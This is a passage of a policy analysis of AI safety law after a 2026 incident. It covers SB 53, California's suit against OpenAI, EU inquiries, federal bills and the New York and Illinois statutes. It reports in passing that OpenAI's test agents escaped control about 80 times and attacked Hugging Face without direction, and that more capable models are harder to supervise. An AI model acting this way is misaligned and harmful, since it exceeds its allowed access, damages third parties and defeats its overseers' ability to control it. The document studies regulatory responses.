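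OpenAI also limited the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, praised the report but said it hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organization. He wanted to know what the company knew and when, which is the kind of information a legal duty to report is supposed to make companies disclose.

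SB 53 may have had benefits that the public can't see. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months, so the Office of Emergency Services may know more than it can publish. Investigators can also compare a company's conduct with the promises in its published safety framework. But Ziosi et al. say California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

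### What officials learned by asking

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on November 16, claiming that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance. Both claims rest on laws much older than SB 53. No enforcement action under SB 53 is publicly known, but unfair competition law also covers conduct that breaks other laws, so Bonta's lawyers might still try to use a breach of SB 53 in the case.

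The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from unsafe practices. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court found that the company had misled its users and counted each user as a separate violation. Under SB 53, a single violation can cost a large developer $1 million.

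The figure of 80 is the most informative thing the investigation has made public, but it comes from OpenAI, and the state has not confirmed 80 separate attacks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says that OpenAI otherwise answered the subpoena mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg." OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that it has worked constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on these claims.

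The European Commission's AI Office also sent requests for information in August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported in October that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's incidents, and that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

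It is unclear how far the companies had to answer. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information." According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Requests about general-purpose models must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The risk of a fine gives the answers more weight than a blog post.

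Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting on the Commission's questions to the two companies. So far the Commission has published nothing about their answers.

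Unlike the Office of Emergency Services, Bonta and the Commission could ask about anything that worried them, without waiting for a company to decide that an incident fitted a legal definition. Legislators could not have listed every warning sign in SB 53 in 2025, but a power to ask questions would have made the omissions matter less.

### Congress after the summer

In 2023 Senator Blumenthal wanted Congress to act on AI before its risks became real. In September 2026 he and Senator Hawley wrote to congressional leaders that the recent incidents "have removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could damage computer systems, and that Congress "cannot delay" much longer (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They wanted a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI.

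The argument for early regulation had become simpler, because its supporters no longer had to persuade anyone that the harm was possible. Others were now arguing that time was running out. Some current and former OpenAI employees warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term," which Bonta's lawyers quoted in their complaint. On September 12 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow the growth of their systems' abilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown.

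Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, expressed a different kind of urgency. "The AI policy window is open, for now," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. He meant a policy window in Kingdon's sense, and his company had a large stake in which policies were adopted. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said Congress needed "to act now and not wait."

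Congress had several bills to choose from:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Obernolte and Trahan, would have the Commerce Department license independent auditors and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk."
- **The AI Kill Switch Act**, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make developers keep the ability to shut down their advanced systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so.
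- **A bill by Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune**, would revise a proposal from 2023. Klobuchar said it would require developers to test their models with government experts. The sponsors had not released the text by mid-September.

The incidents did not inspire all of this. Obernolte and Trahan had published their first draft in June, and both House bills appeared on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. But the news helped the bills. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that a bipartisan bill as serious as the FRONTIER Act would have been "a pipe dream" not long before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*.

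House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Two days later he said that companies worried about the pace could slow down on their own ("They can self-police, they can self-regulate"), but that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium on AI development, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported. Like Cruz in 2025, he feared a loss that the country could not recover, but his concern was market and military position. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. California's lawsuit gives that last claim some support, since Bonta could sue without a new law, and a win would strengthen that support.

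On September 29, the day Bonta served his subpoena, Trump met the heads of several AI companies and OpenAI's Greg Brockman at the White House to sign an accord on "super intelligence." Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX also signed. CBS News describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls." OpenAI's internal controls failed in July, and the state alleges that the company had already assured the public that its tests were under strict control.

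No bill had enough support to pass when Roll Call surveyed Congress in mid-September, and the House then left until after the elections. Obernolte had hoped to have a bill signed by the end of the year, but Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act in late November. Lieu had proposed a select committee on AI if Democrats won the House, which they did.

### Who was right?

"It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," Scott Wiener told Mission Local. In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress had called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical." Within two years, AI agents were attacking another company with nobody directing them. Wiener was right that the danger was real. Two of the eight, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, say they don't regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still wants federal regulation instead.

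But the early-window argument also depends on control becoming harder with time, and the evidence for that is mixed. Politically, control seems to have become easier. OpenAI is asking California for stricter rules, and both parties in Congress have bills. California sued the company even though AI firms attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. The industry's importance to the state's finances may make it harder to confront in future, but as of November it had not stopped the state from acting.

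The technical situation is worse. In the autumn OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Wiener himself says that "the genie is out of the bottle" with the many AI models that anyone can already download. If both are right, some control is gone for good and more may be lost. A law requiring companies to supervise their models does little good if nobody knows how.

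Passing a law early was also not enough. SB 53 covered the type of incident that occurred in July, but it did little because the breach did not involve the harm the law required. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have put state policy about two years ahead. One of its yearly outside audits might have revealed that OpenAI could not see what its agents were doing. Nobody can test these claims now, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made his.

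Those who preferred to wait can argue that waiting has so far done little harm compared with the disasters the bills were written to prevent. They can also argue that the evidence led to better proposals, since OpenAI's call for monitoring during tests addresses a weakness that SB 53's drafters had not singled out. But that evidence became public because Hugging Face noticed an intruder and companies then chose to talk about it. An attack on a less watchful victim might have stayed quiet, as the one in May did.

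Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, predicted in 2024 that proof of danger would probably prompt the federal government to act. The July breach provided that proof, and by the end of November it had led to hearings, letters, bills and a voluntary accord, but no statute on frontier models. However, Ball thought waiting would be too late only if governments stayed indifferent for something like 6 to 18 months. Counted from the breach, that period ends between January 2027 and January 2028. Democrats will control both houses of Congress for most of that time, and Trump will still have to sign whatever they pass.

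## Did the first laws limit what later laws could do?

A law that is easy to amend can still shape later laws if other states use it as their starting point. California's legislators can amend SB 53 whenever they and the governor agree. But by 2026, New York and Illinois, whose voters had no say in SB 53, had based their own statutes on its text, including compromises that Wiener had accepted to get his bill signed.

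### How California's text spread

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois' SB 315 repeats this design almost line by line. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the act as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York." The Illinois General Assembly's text lists the same ten subjects for a framework as SB 53 and sets the same 30-day deadline for explaining a change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical. The firm concludes that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

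Copying California's law gave companies fewer rules to learn, but Illinois also copied a weak rule, under which developers must report stolen model weights only if someone is killed or injured. The Illinois legislature sent the act to the governor on June 26, 2026, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline won't help if a breach doesn't count as an incident, and now at least two legislatures have to fix the definition.

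### What New York kept and what it lost

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act before SB 53 became law, and companies had already influenced the New York bill's text. Bores told Tech Brew that he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024, then revised the bill after several rounds of their comments.

Governor Hochul had until the end of 2025 to decide on the bill. She opened negotiations with a proposal "nearly verbatim to California SB 53," City & State (2025) reported. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its whole text with California's law. After an apparent stalemate, legislative leaders won back some provisions. Hochul signed the bill on December 19 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

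| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spend enough on compute | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue, as in California |
| Dangerous models | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, as in California |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, as in California, then $3 million for repeat violations |
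| Start | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

The penalty figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original start date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)* (2025).

New York also went further than California in some ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that has no counterpart in California. The sponsors listed these additions in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Officials will therefore hear about problems sooner and have staff to follow them up. But the June version of the bill would also have let the state act against a company whose safeguards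 were unreasonable, while the final law mostly holds each company to its own plan.

SB 53 may have weakened New York's law, but it may also have made the law more likely to be enacted. It is unclear how much SB 53 contributed to the changes in the bill. Hochul said the original lacked specificity, and she might have weakened it anyway. Caitlin Andrews of IAPP attributes the changes to competing pressure from the technology industry and from sponsors who wanted stronger rules (Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Still, SB 53 gave Hochul a finished text that another large state's governor had already signed. Without it, she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York would have no frontier AI law.

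The early-window argument may also have weakened the sponsors' bargaining position. Bores said in December that New York was "seizing this narrow window." A sponsor who believes the window is narrow has good reason to accept a weaker law now rather than hold out for a stronger one next year, and a governor who wants changes can take advantage of that.

### What California gave up

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 in the summer of 2025 in response to its opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes, and five of them show how far later laws have reversed that narrowing.

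| Given up in September 2025 | Restored by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Yearly independent audits from 2030 | In Illinois, from 2028 |
| The heaviest duties for developers with over $100 million in revenue | No, New York and Illinois also chose $500 million |
| A maximum penalty of $10 million | Partly: New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations |
| Reports of stolen weights even if nobody is hurt | Not in Illinois, which copied the narrower duty |
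| Local governments' power to regulate frontier models | California has not restored it, and Illinois has removed it too |

The concessions did not visibly win over the trade groups. In September, two still opposed the bill and three more opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The concessions probably mattered more to Newsom, who had vetoed the previous bill.

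The lower penalty makes the law weaker against the companies it was written for. For the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. A company could rationally risk the fine, though it might still worry about its reputation.

Losing the local power probably matters little for now, because a developer offers the same model everywhere and a single city would struggle to regulate it. But if the state legislature is slow to respond to the next incident, a city can't step in. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois clause as barring cities from regulating AI, but its wording covers only frontier models, so Chicago could probably still set rules for hiring software, for example. New York's law does not address local regulation.

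### How audits came back

By July 2026 California's legislators had removed audit requirements from SB 53 and from other bills on health care AI and companion chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) reports that the state had not yet enacted any bill requiring independent audits of AI. It quotes a letter from business groups that calls the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and says there are no complete standards for audits or for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a way to decide who may audit and by what rules. That conclusion assumes the opponents' stated objection is their real one, and they could raise another once the rules exist.

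Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, that begin to supply those rules:

- **AB 1405** creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. The digest published as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says that auditors must avoid financial or other relationships that would impair their independence. An earlier version would have started in 2027.
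- **SB 813** tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations," auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and SB 813 states this explicitly, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a press release from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said it carried out a main recommendation of the governor's experts by "establishing independent, third-party evaluations." The release also calls the framework voluntary. Companies do have a modest incentive to get an audit, because a court may take it into account if someone sues over harm from an AI system, although the audit won't settle the case.

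Lawmakers cut back SB 813 itself, removing a proposed commission before the bill became law. The July version would have created a commission of at least seven members to write two levels of safety standard, one for legal compliance and one for developers that do substantially better. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. TechNet, a trade group, warned of conflicting state standards.

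The two laws could still make an audit requirement easier to pass, because they address the objection that business groups raised. If California adopted an audit requirement in 2027, the audits could begin in 2030, the year set in the July 2025 version of SB 53. But Illinois' auditors will start work in 2028, a year before California's registry has to open, so California may borrow Illinois' methods.

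Neither law changes what counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53, even though Newsom signed both about two months after the Hugging Face breach.

### Should SB 53 be the national standard?

In February 2026 Wiener said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, although he thought it was too soon to judge how well the month-old law was working. He argued that the federal government could not reasonably refuse to regulate AI and also tell the states not to. He also said that audit rules could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast.

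Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI regulation, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework." It objects to four omissions:

- **Verification.** Nobody checks routinely whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
- **Standards.** A company could comply by announcing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and it could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.
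- **Updating.** California can revise its law fairly easily, but Congress might take years to do so even if most members agreed on the change.
- **Emergency response.** A company that discovers a serious risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

The events of 2026 support the first objection, because Hugging Face, not a regulator, noticed OpenAI's agents. The third objection explains why the same text can be acceptable as a California law and dangerous as a federal one. In the decision model, a law needs more evidence to justify it when its mistakes are harder to undo. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change which developers the law covers, what their frameworks must contain and which incidents they must report. Wiener could reply that a weak federal law would at least bind developers outside the three states, but developers' frameworks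 already apply to the models they sell nationwide.

The dispute also depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. A floor, which Trahan proposed in November 2026, lets states require more than the federal rule does, while a ceiling prevents them from doing so. If Congress had enacted SB 53's terms as a ceiling in early 2026, New York could not have enforced its 72-hour deadline, Illinois could not have required audits, and Congress could not have seen whether either rule worked. With a floor, both states could have gone ahead, and Congress could later have copied the better ideas.

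States could tighten a federal floor but not loosen it, so a floor suits a legislator who thinks SB 53 is more likely to prove too weak than too strict. Wiener's two claims are consistent only if he meant a floor, because a ceiling would have blocked the audits he expected to come back.

### Who benefits from keeping the model

Companies that have learned one set of rules have a reason to want the next state to copy it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois act, even though it requires audits. Their support makes a copied bill easier to pass. It may also make the rules harder to repeal, because a developer that already publishes a framework gains little by letting a new rival skip the work.

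Auditors also have an interest in these laws. SB 813's supporters included Eticas, which audits algorithms. A July draft of the bill reserved a commission seat for a practicing accountant to represent the accounting and auditing profession. The seat disappeared with the commission, but AB 1405 excuses licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. Once Illinois developers have to buy an audit every year, audit firms will have income to protect. They may then defend the requirement even if the audits reveal very little, which would make it hard to remove, and they may press other states to adopt it.

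Some investors and AI companies have tried to deter legislators from sponsoring such bills. Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC, made Bores its first target in November 2025. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The fund could affect future laws without changing any existing law if legislators elsewhere decide that a bill isn't worth a hostile campaign. Voting records don't include bills that legislators were afraid to introduce, but Illinois' legislature did pass its audit requirement about six months after the fund named Bores as a target. California's Senate gave SB 813 its final approval by 37 votes to none, though that bill was easier to support because it imposes no duty on developers.

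### Lock-in or a first step?

The strongest evidence that SB 53 limited later laws comes from New York, where Hochul used it as her opening offer against a stricter bill. The identical revenue thresholds and the incident definition that Illinois copied are also evidence of this. But similar pressures could have produced similar laws without any copying. Companies lobbied in every state, and Newsom had rejected the stricter SB 1047 before Wiener introduced SB 53.

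New York and Illinois each added something that California's law lacks, which is evidence against lock-in. The later laws are not stricter in every respect, though. New York's has no whistleblower protection, and Illinois' frameworks are not due until 2028, two years after California's law took effect. Illinois did show that a legislature could require the audits California had dropped and still win the largest developers' support.

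The June 2026 federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan borrowed California's definitions but went further still. It would have required large developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year to assess both whether the framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. Illinois' auditors mainly check compliance.

SB 53 has not satisfied all its supporters in the industry either. In 2024 Anthropic thought it was not yet obvious what kind of outside testing would be appropriate. It later supported SB 53, but within a year, in June 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency" and treat frontier models somewhat like airplanes, with mandatory tests and a government power to block unsafe releases.

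So far the states have mostly added faster reporting, more staff and more checks. They have not restored the rule against releasing dangerous models that was in both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. A sponsor in a fourth state can copy the design that three governors have signed or propose a release rule, which the governors of California and New York refused to accept.
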